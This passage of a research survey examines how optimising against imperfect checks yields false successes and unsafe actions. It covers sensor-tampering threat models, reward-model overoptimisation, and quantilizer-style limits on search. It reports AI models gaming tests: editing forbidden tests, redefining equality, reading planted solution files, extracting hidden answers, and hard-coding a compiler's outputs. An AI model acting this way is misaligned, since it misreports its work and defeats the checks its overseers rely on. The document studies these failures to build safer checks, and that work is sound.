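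Some researchers have turned the cycle into a method for improving checks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, one language model tries to get full marks without doing the task, a second patches the grader, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. After each patch, the attacking model must look for exploits it had not revealed before. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which the attacker can read the grader's code and attacks again after every accepted repair. The loop may stop when the attacker runs out of attempts, but a stronger attacker might still find an exploit.

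A patch can also make the check worse. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote for programming tasks rejected the known correct solution. A patch that rejects good solutions lowers the pass rate for safe actions, which can raise the unsafe share even if the patch blocks an exploit.

Sometimes a single patch is enough to stop an agent from exploiting its grader. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, describes training an agent with the test's grader as the reward. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model that did part of the grading to give false passes. After a general check on style was added, follow-up experiments showed no further exploitation. This is encouraging, but the agent had exploited the grader only on search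 tasks where a correct solution makes a single change, so it had far fewer options than Yudkowsky's system has.

Even when patching works, it removes the obvious flaws first. Suppose, for illustration, that a check has 90 obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones. Each time developers examine the system, they have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each obvious flaw, but only a 1% chance for each subtle one.

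| Round | Flaws at the start | Subtle flaws | Flaws found in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 81 |
| 2 | about 19 | 52% | 8 |
| 3 | about 11 | 92% | 0.9 |
| 4 | about 10 | 99% | 0.2 |

By the fourth round, the developers find about 1/450 as many flaws as in the first, but the number present has fallen only tenfold. Nearly all the remaining flaws are subtle, and a planner that can exploit them will look safe in most examinations.

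In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano warns of the same danger for sensors. If developers keep improving their measurements in response to tampering, their systems may work well for a long time and then abruptly and catastrophically disempower humanity. A long record of good results would be reassuring only if the remaining ways to tamper were as easy to notice as the earlier ones.

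### Making tampering harder than the task

Designers can try to harden the measurements before exploits appear, so that tampering is more difficult than doing the task. In the earlier example, one candidate plan in 10,000 did the job and one in 10,000 only appeared to, so half of the apparent successes were false. If better sensors reduced the fakes to one in a million, only about 1% of apparent successes would be false. But a task 100 times harder would bring the proportion back to half, so the sensors have to improve as tasks get harder.

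Christiano suggests using many redundant sensors and having people attack them to learn how they fail. He gives several reasons this could work. Other AI systems could help design and test the sensors. People could study a record of actions and observations and reject it if anything looked odd in a way that could have been avoided, so they would not need a sensor that reliably detects tampering. Many of the most worrying plans involve creating another agent to do the tampering, and people could watch for that specifically.

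Redundancy works best if the sensors fail for different reasons. If five cameras each miss one tampering plan in 10, independently of the others, only one plan in 100,000 will fool all five. But if one plan in 1,000 uses a replica diamond that fools every camera, about 99% of the tampering plans that pass will use a replica. A sixth camera would hardly help, though a scale might. A planner that searches for plans that pass all the checks is likely to find this shared weakness.

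### Sensors left out of the score

Designers can also hold some sensors out of the planner's score. In the version Wentworth describes in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the predictor forecasts every sensor's readings, but the planner chooses its plan using only some of them. People then compare the two sets of predicted readings. If the main camera is predicted to show a diamond and a held-out camera is predicted to show an empty room, the plan probably involves tampering.

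The planner gains nothing by fooling the held-out sensors. If fooling them takes any resources that it could use to improve the readings that count, it will choose a plan that leaves those sensors alone. Wentworth thinks this is probably enough to detect tampering by the planner itself.

*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises an objection to a related proposal in which a model learns to answer people's questions about the vault, and people use the held-out sensors to decide which answers were correct. ARC worries that the model would learn to predict all the readings and say whatever a person would conclude from them. Predicting them all may not be much harder than predicting one, because the model might find the extra sensors or guess their locations from what the owner did in the past.

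Training the model only on data from before the new sensors existed might not solve the problem, because a capable model with general knowledge of the world could still guess that the owner might have hidden a microphone. The objection applies less directly to Wentworth's version, which has no model that learns to answer questions and whose predictor is supposed to know about every sensor. That version depends on the planner's score staying independent of the held-out readings.

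Even then, a plan can fool a held-out sensor by accident. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a screen placed far from two cameras can block both, although the planner needed to fool only one. Another added that this becomes more likely as the number of ordinary sensors grows. If the planner has to fool a grid of cameras, a counterfeit diamond may be the easiest way to do it, and it will fool the few held-out cameras too. The held-out sensors should therefore measure something different, such as weight or sound.

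The method also loses value when developers act on what it reveals. Wentworth agreed with a commenter who called it a recipe for finding out once that a design has failed. If developers keep changing the design until the readings agree, they are themselves searching for a design that passes.

How much this matters depends on what the developers do with the designs that the held-out sensors expose. Suppose that 50% of possible designs are honest, 40% tamper with only the main sensors, and 10% tamper with all of them. If the developers discard each exposed design and draw a new one at random, one in six of the designs that pass (about 17%) will be dishonest, however many they discard. If they instead adjust each exposed design until its readings agree, and half of those adjustments only extend the tampering to the held-out sensors while the rest make the design honest, the proportion rises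 to 30%.

In practice, nobody knows the percentages. Another commenter argued that each failure is evidence that tampering is common, so a later pass should reassure the developers less, though it would still provide some reassurance for several attempts. They suggested keeping more sets of sensors in reserve. The first commenter accepted the reasoning but feared that a team planning to do this would repeat it too often and fool itself.

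An outside thief may want to fool everyone, and held-out sensors don't remove that incentive. Wentworth suggests using earlier readings against a thief with limited information. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the thief's fake picture of the diamond will lack it. This fails if the thief knows the diamond perfectly, or if the fake was already in place when the recordings began.

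Another proposal is to ask the predictor what a sensor *would* show if someone installed it. Designers could place real sensors at random, train a model to predict each one's reading from its description, and then ask about thousands of imaginary sensors. ARC points out that the model has only predicted readings from real sensors. When asked about an imaginary one, it may predict whatever would end up in the data set if a person entered that description. And if the system tampers with every sensor it finds, the correct prediction for an additional sensor may be a false reading.

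### Experiments that look for tampering

People could also investigate after the plan has run. For example, another AI system might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. ARC describes two ways this could fail. The original system may have tampered so thoroughly that no experiment can reveal the truth, because it controls the instruments or has incapacitated the person who would use them. The experiment may also be a form of tampering that creates convincing evidence of a problem when nothing is wrong.

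Allowing only experiments that people fully understand would prevent this, but such simple experiments may not expose a sophisticated fake. An alternative is to measure how many steps it takes to produce evidence of tampering, assuming that revealing a real problem takes fewer steps than creating a false one.

ARC's counterexample is a system that can make its tampering harder to undo. If it spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, it takes N steps to reveal what it did. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and 10 to reveal, so it looks suspicious. If the system spends 3,100 steps, revealing the problem takes 300, which is more than the 200 needed to tamper with an honest vault from scratch. The most thoroughly corrupted vault would therefore look safer than an honest one. (ARC itself uses 1,100 steps in its example, but these take only 100 to undo, so by its own formula the reversal comes later.)

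People might recognise hidden tampering by its resemblance to tampering they can see. Someone who can make a camera show a diamond can probably make it show something impossible with nearly the same actions. ARC replies that some plans may fail completely after any small change. In its extreme example, a system commits in advance to a code computed from its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if the actions don't match. Changing one action then stops the tampering instead of making it visible. If people reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the plans that remain may be brittle in this way.

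ARC claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. It looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal that has even one possible failure. Someone who wants to reduce the risk in a particular system could reasonably use several of these methods together, especially if the planner has few ways to affect the sensors.

One of Christiano's two reservations about relying on hardened sensors concerns what a predictive model learns to treat as a sensor reading. If the model learns that a reading is whatever ends up in a data set in a data centre, a successful robot rebellion could always produce perfect readings by rewriting the data afterwards, and better cameras would not help. He would prefer a method that depends less on how the model generalises.

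His other reservation is that all the most capable AI systems might be disposed to tamper, and that only the balance of physical power would prevent them. He thinks such a world would be unstable, since one mistaken assumption or outside shock could upset that balance. He describes this as a vague unease and accepts that a careful study of the actual risks might resolve it.

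## How often apparent success has proved false in AI systems

Researchers have often taken AI output that passed one check and tested it with a more careful one. Most of these studies measure false success rather than danger, since the output is usually a poor answer or a faulty program that harms nobody. They are still relevant to unsafe actions, because in both cases a weaker check passes something that a more careful one would reject.

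The published percentages measure different things. Some give the *false share*, the proportion of false successes among the outputs that pass, which corresponds to the unsafe share. Others give the proportion of all attempts in which a system took a forbidden shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating by models that write programs, counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests. If it counted all attempts, a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat. The paper also notes that a program can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so this result does not prove cheating.

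### Reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how response quality changes as a system is optimised more strongly for this score. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they measured quality with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called gold scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

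They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of n responses or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to raise the score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The researchers measured search pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original models. For the best of n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. If the original model's average gold score is zero, the results fit these formulas:

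best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the harm from further selection. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. These points can be far apart in n because d grows slowly as n increases. If the peak came at n = 25, for example, some gain would remain until n reached about 23,000. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

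Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. More training data also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which strong selection favours responses unlike the proxy's training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied this amount but did not yield an explicit law for it.

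These curves show average quality, so they don't give the share of apparent successes that were false. The gold judge was also a reward model, so it may have some of the same errors as the proxies, and human judges might have seen quality fall sooner.

### Trying again until the tests pass

Software tests make false success easier to count, because a program either passes or fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that write programs until one passes, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used two collections of short problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP. The standard tests for both cover few cases, so they used larger sets of tests for the same problems to judge more reliably whether programs were correct. They generated at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each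 MBPP problem.

Among programs that passed the standard tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger tests more often. For some models, so many passing programs failed the larger tests that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Coding problems with poor standard tests accounted for most of the effect.

The false share also rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the earlier result that a planner which takes the first passing candidate has the same risk however many it draws, because that result applies to one task at a time and Stroebl and colleagues averaged over many tasks.

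Suppose that 80 of 100 problems are easy. Each attempt at an easy problem passes half the time, and 2% of the passing programs are wrong. On the 20 hard problems, an attempt passes 1% of the time, and half of the passing programs are wrong. With one attempt per problem, about 2% of all passing programs are wrong, because nearly all of them solve easy problems. With up to 200 attempts per problem, most hard problems also yield a passing program, so the share of passing programs that are wrong rises to about 11%, even though the chance that a passing program is wrong is the same as before for each problem.

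Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a model should make before stopping. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave zero if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing. At that penalty, a passing program is worth using only if its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

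The share of apparent successes that proved false rose sharply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and only gradually for others, such as the Code Llama family. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real faults reported in open-source Python projects. A system writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which counts as a fix if it passes automatic tests. Two groups of researchers re-examined patches that had passed.

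Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches written by three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the fault. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches.

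Differing patches can still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, applied a stricter check by asking four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project). They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models without being told who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

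| Better judge | Cases | False share |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests | Passing patches from three tools | 7.8% |
| Tests that expose differences, then inspection | 77 inspected patches | about 11% (estimate for all passing patches) |
| Project maintainers | 265 passing patches | about half (after adjustment) |

The figures differ partly because maintainers require more than working code. They rejected some patches for poor style and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the fault. A badly written patch that works is not a false success in the same sense as one that leaves the fault in place. The AI systems also got only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the systems could not write acceptable patches. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models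 may do better.

### Larger programs

A test suite covers less of what can go wrong as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and use them to improve their programs. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. A reference program passed both sets of tests. The researchers compared the agents' results over about 2,000 runs.

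Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Programs by one agent, Claude Code, scored on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each kind of query separately, and the parts of the program that did so could not pass information to one another.

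The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. During the search, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it used an existing compiler to get the answers to the visible tests and wrote them into a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

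Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. But honest mistakes can also produce a gap. If each feature works in 90% of unusual cases, independently of the others, a hidden test that needs three features to work in such cases passes about 73% of the time. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were common. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents cheat.

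Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Tasks designed to expose cheating

To separate cheating from honest mistakes, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions ask for a function that counts certain numbers correctly, but one test requires the wrong count. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. Any program that passes has therefore broken the instructions, so every pass is a false success by design, and the useful figure is how often models pass.

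GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one test had a wrong answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks in which one test had a wrong answer. Some models edited the tests even though they were told not to. Others redefined what "equal" means so that any answer counted as correct, or made a function return a different answer on the second call.

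Small changes in the instructions had large effects. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was instructed to stop and report a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues also let models hand an impossible task back to a person. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

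Tasks in real use usually have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks of this kind, including searching logs and building data pipelines. A separate program recomputed the right answers and searched the record of each run for shortcuts. In one case, a model read the program that checked submissions, saw that this program never opened the trained model the task required, and passed by submitting invented results and an empty file.

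The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs had been flagged by mistake, and none of the unflagged runs contained a shortcut. A run can include a shortcut and still give the right answer, so the shortcut rates don't measure the share of apparent successes that were false.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a folder containing the solution and tests in each of 89 programming tasks. Software recorded whenever a model opened one of these files. The table shows the number of runs in which each model did so.

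| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 87 (34%) | 14 of 88 (16%) | 0 of 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 88 (31%) | 15 of 86 (17%) | 0 of 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 of 88 (23%) | 10 of 85 (12%) | 0 of 88 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 of 89 (45%) | 22 of 88 (25%) | 4 of 88 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 of 86 (48%) | 52 of 87 (60%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

The first column is weak evidence of cheating because a notice in the folder described the contents but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read and offered to start again. The second column is stronger evidence because the general warning was to avoid any unintended way of solving the task. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, since developers can forbid cheating in general but seldom know which loophole a model will find.

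The four models other than Gemini were also run on two older tests of cheating, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks from EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three, yet cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on other kinds.

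### A time horizon that depends on cheating

False success can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

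METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
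| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but this ratio does not measure the share of successes that were false. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and its estimate is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, the crossing point is beyond the longest task, and a few results can move it a long way. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

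METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models. The lowest figure may be too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

### Harder tasks

In theory, the share of apparent successes that are false rises as real success becomes rarer, if faking it stays easy. Several of these studies fit that pattern. Roth and colleagues found that models opened the planted files more often in harder tasks. Thaman found that models took more shortcuts in longer chains of tasks. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

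In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden results also grew with the size of the program. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs was about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs had features that were hard to combine, and some long ones divided easily into parts.

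The effect of difficulty is also hard to separate from other factors. Roth and colleagues measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task, and a longer run gives a model more time to come across the planted folder. The extra time probably explains only part of the increase, since half of the models' first visits to the folder came in the first quarter of a run. GPT-5 cheated much more often on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench, perhaps partly because Zhong and colleagues gave models more tools for the SWE-bench tasks.

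### More attempts

More attempts usually increased false success, but they often increased real success too. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times with feedback, the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

In SpecBench, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often widened. The results depended on both the agent and the search method. AIDE, a method that explores several branches and expands the most promising one, gave Codex its best results on the hidden tests but gave OpenCode its largest gap. In the best-of-N experiment with safety filters, one reward model made selection riskier and another made it safer.

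### Training against the check

Thaman compared two models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. If each task in a chain counts once, each model faced 180 tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 1 of them and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 25. The difference is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not be the sole cause, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

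According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of *Countdown-Code*, when 1% of the examples in a model's first round of training contained cheating, the model went on to cheat heavily during reinforcement learning.

Training does not always have this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts in Thaman's tests, and the rate of shortcuts varied widely with how developers had trained their models. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than picking the best of n samples before quality began to fall. The outcome depends on how well the training reward detects cheating and on when developers stop training.

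### More capable models

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models produce fewer false successes. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Stroebl and colleagues found more false successes among weaker models, and weaker models also had larger gaps in SpecBench.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference. The gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation in both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

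METR's study of maintainers gives weak evidence that the problem is growing. After adjustment, the pass rate on automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would accept patches. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

Capability may affect mistakes and cheating differently, which would reconcile these results. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes that weak tests miss, so its passing programs are more often correct when it can solve the task honestly. It may also be better at finding loopholes, which matters more when an honest solution is impossible or very hard. ImpossibleBench tests models only on tasks with no honest solution, so it can't show the benefit of making fewer mistakes.

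No study cited here varies capability while holding everything else fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, does not infer a general effect of model size from cheating rates, because models also differ in their training, instructions and tasks. It recommends that researchers report whether a model could see the tests, how they decided what counted as cheating, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. In Thaman's tests, closing loopholes cut the shortcut rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of correct solutions.

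## Limiting how hard the search presses

Developers may never find every flaw in a check, but they can limit how hard the planner searches so that it rarely finds the flaws that remain. Armstrong proposed this for siren worlds, and other researchers have since found versions with mathematical guarantees. All of these methods give up some of the benefit of searching, and most of the guarantees are useful only if the candidate actions were fairly safe before the search began.

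### Good enough instead of best

Armstrong suggests deciding in advance what would count as an acceptable world and then picking at random among the acceptable ones. Economists call this *satisficing*. A siren world's extraordinary score doesn't make it more likely to be picked than a barely acceptable world, so the selection risk equals the unsafe share. Taking the first acceptable world carries the same risk and needs less searching.

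However, the height of the bar matters a great deal. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 2.5% of the candidates that pass the check are unsafe, and their scores contain much larger errors than those of safe candidates. The table, calculated from the simulation's settings, shows what would happen if the system returned the first candidate that passed the check and scored above a fixed bar.

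| Minimum score | Selection risk | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 5 |
| 1.0 | 3.3% | 16 |
| 1.2 | 15% | 96 |
| 1.4 | 69% | about 600 |
| 1.6 | 98% | about 1,200 |

A modest bar makes this system safer because it removes a larger proportion of unsafe candidates than of safe ones. A high bar makes it almost as dangerous as choosing the best of thousands of candidates. No candidate in the simulation has a true reward above 0.8, so a candidate can clear a bar of 1.4 only if its reward is greatly overestimated. In a real system, the designer may not know the highest true reward available.

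Armstrong's other remedy is to search a small set. Among 1,000 random worlds, the best-looking one is very unlikely to be deceptive, but it is unlikely to be good either. He guesses that finding good worlds would require searching at least a trillion, but a larger search is more likely to include a deceptive one.

To find better worlds with a small search, Armstrong would consider only realistic ones. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions on issues people consider important produce 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33 million. If each world had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being deceptive, the risk of including any deceptive world in the search would be at most about 0.003%. If the chance were one in a million, the search would include about 34 deceptive worlds on average. The method therefore depends on choosing decisions that rarely lead to deceptive worlds.

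### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a method whose guarantee holds whatever errors the score contains. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let p(x) be the probability of action x in the base distribution, and let h(x) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer picks each action in it with probability p(x)/q and never picks any other. Therefore

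expected harm = sum over the top actions of (p(x)/q)·h(x) ≤ (1/q) × sum over all actions of p(x)·h(x)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of a random draw from the base distribution. A quantilizer can therefore multiply expected harm by at most 1/q. If one action in a million in the base distribution is unsafe and q is 0.001, the risk is at most 0.1%. It reaches that level only if every unsafe action ranks in the top thousandth. If scores are unrelated to safety, the risk stays at one in a million.

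Choosing the best of 1,000 random draws has almost the same worst case, since the chance that any of them is unsafe is about 0.1%. The methods differ when more computing power allows more draws. With a million draws, the best-scoring action could be unsafe 63% of the time. A planner that picks at random from the top 1,000 of those million draws still has a risk of at most 0.1%, because the million draws contain one unsafe action on average, and that action has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked.

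The drawback is that the same limit applies to good actions. If the base distribution gives a brilliant plan a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks it at most one time in a million. A smaller q would make the plan more likely but would raise the limit on harm by the same factor. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, called quantilization a "safety-capabilities tradeoff dial" that does not particularly solve safety.

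The bound is also not useful if the base distribution is not safe enough. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe and q is 0.001, the bound on the risk is 100%. In the language-model test by Wachi and colleagues, 9.1% of the responses that passed the check were unsafe. Picking at random from the top half of those responses would limit the risk to about 18%, but picking from the top tenth would limit it only to 91%.

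A natural choice for the base distribution is human behaviour, since people seldom cause disasters by accident. But a planner is most useful for tasks that people don't know how to do, and for these the distribution must come from somewhere else. The same commenter suggested starting with a model of human behaviour and updating it on what worked, but thought this would lead back to the original problem. Actions that fooled the check would also count as having worked, so the update would make them more common.

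Quantilizing one step at a time can also remove the protection that quantilizing whole plans provides. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000 in the base distribution, so the whole plan has a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans with q = 0.001 picks the harmful plan at most one time in a million. If it instead ranks the options at each step with the same q, and the harmful step scores highest each time, it always carries out the plan.

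Repeated search has the same effect. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the cross-entropy method kept the best tenth of its candidates in each of 30 rounds. If each round discarded the other nine-tenths and drew again from what was left, an action's probability could rise by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and a guarantee based on the original distribution would then be useless.

### Limiting the average change

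A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Wachi and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only a limit on an average. Their starting point is the distribution of responses that pass the check, with unsafe share κ. Let w be the factor by which a selection method multiplies the probability of a response. The average of w over the starting distribution is always 1. The average of w² is the *coverage coefficient*, C, which is 1 if the method changes nothing and grows as it concentrates on fewer responses. Their Theorem 5.1 implies

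selection risk ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

The proof uses the fact that the selection risk minus κ is the covariance between w and being unsafe. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are √(C − 1) and √(κ(1 − κ)).

With an unsafe share of 1% and a coverage coefficient of 2, the risk is at most 10.95%. A method reaches this limit if it makes every unsafe response about 11 times as likely and every safe one about 10% less likely. The average of w² is only 2 because so few responses are unsafe.

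A quantilizer that keeps the top half also has a coverage coefficient of 2, but it never more than doubles the probability of any response, so its risk can't exceed 2%. The table compares the two bounds for methods with the same coefficient.

| Unsafe share | Coverage coefficient | Limit from the coefficient | Limit for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10.95% | 2% |
| 1% | 5 | 20.9% | 5% |
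| 0.01% | 2 | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Because of the square root, making the check 100 times better lowers the general bound only about tenfold. But the bound covers any way of choosing among responses that pass, if someone can calculate or limit C. It doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

The theorem also limits the unsafe share of the responses that pass. An unsafe response should have a safety score of zero, so one that passes a threshold b has an error of at least b. The unsafe share is therefore at most the average squared error divided by b² and by the fraction of responses that pass. If the average squared error is 0.01, the threshold is 0.95 and half of all responses pass, no more than about 2.2% of those that pass are unsafe.

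### A pessimistic sampler

To apply their bound, Wachi and colleagues built constrained pessimistic sampling, which adapts a 2025 proposal by Audrey Huang and colleagues for choosing among language-model responses without a safety filter. The method searches for the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty of (β/2)(C − 1), where β sets the penalty's strength. It also limits scores to a fixed range so that one very large score can't outweigh the penalty.

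The resulting sampler sets a cut-off, ignores responses that score below it, and gives each of the others extra weight in proportion to how far it exceeds the cut-off. For example, suppose three equally likely responses score 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the cut-off is 0 and the sampler picks the responses with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With β = 2, the cut-off falls to −1 and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Plain best-of-N would always pick the response that scores 2 if it were among the candidates.

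The coverage coefficient C can't exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the range of scores. If scores range from 0 to 4 and β is 4, C is at most 2, however many candidates the system draws.

In the simulation, the sampler greatly reduced the rise in risk. In the language-model test with the Beaver reward model, its risk stayed closer than best-of-N's to the rate for a passing response chosen at random. Its responses got lower Beaver scores than best-of-N's but better scores from another language model, GPT-5 mini, which rated quality and penalized unsafe and unresponsive answers.

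With the Skywork reward model, the sampler did worse than plain best-of-N. At N = 256, 8.7% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Strong selection made the system safer with Skywork, and the sampler lost part of that benefit because it sometimes chose lower-ranked responses. Limiting the search is a precaution for developers who don't know whether safe or unsafe candidates will score highest, and Wachi and colleagues do not claim that their sampler is always safer.

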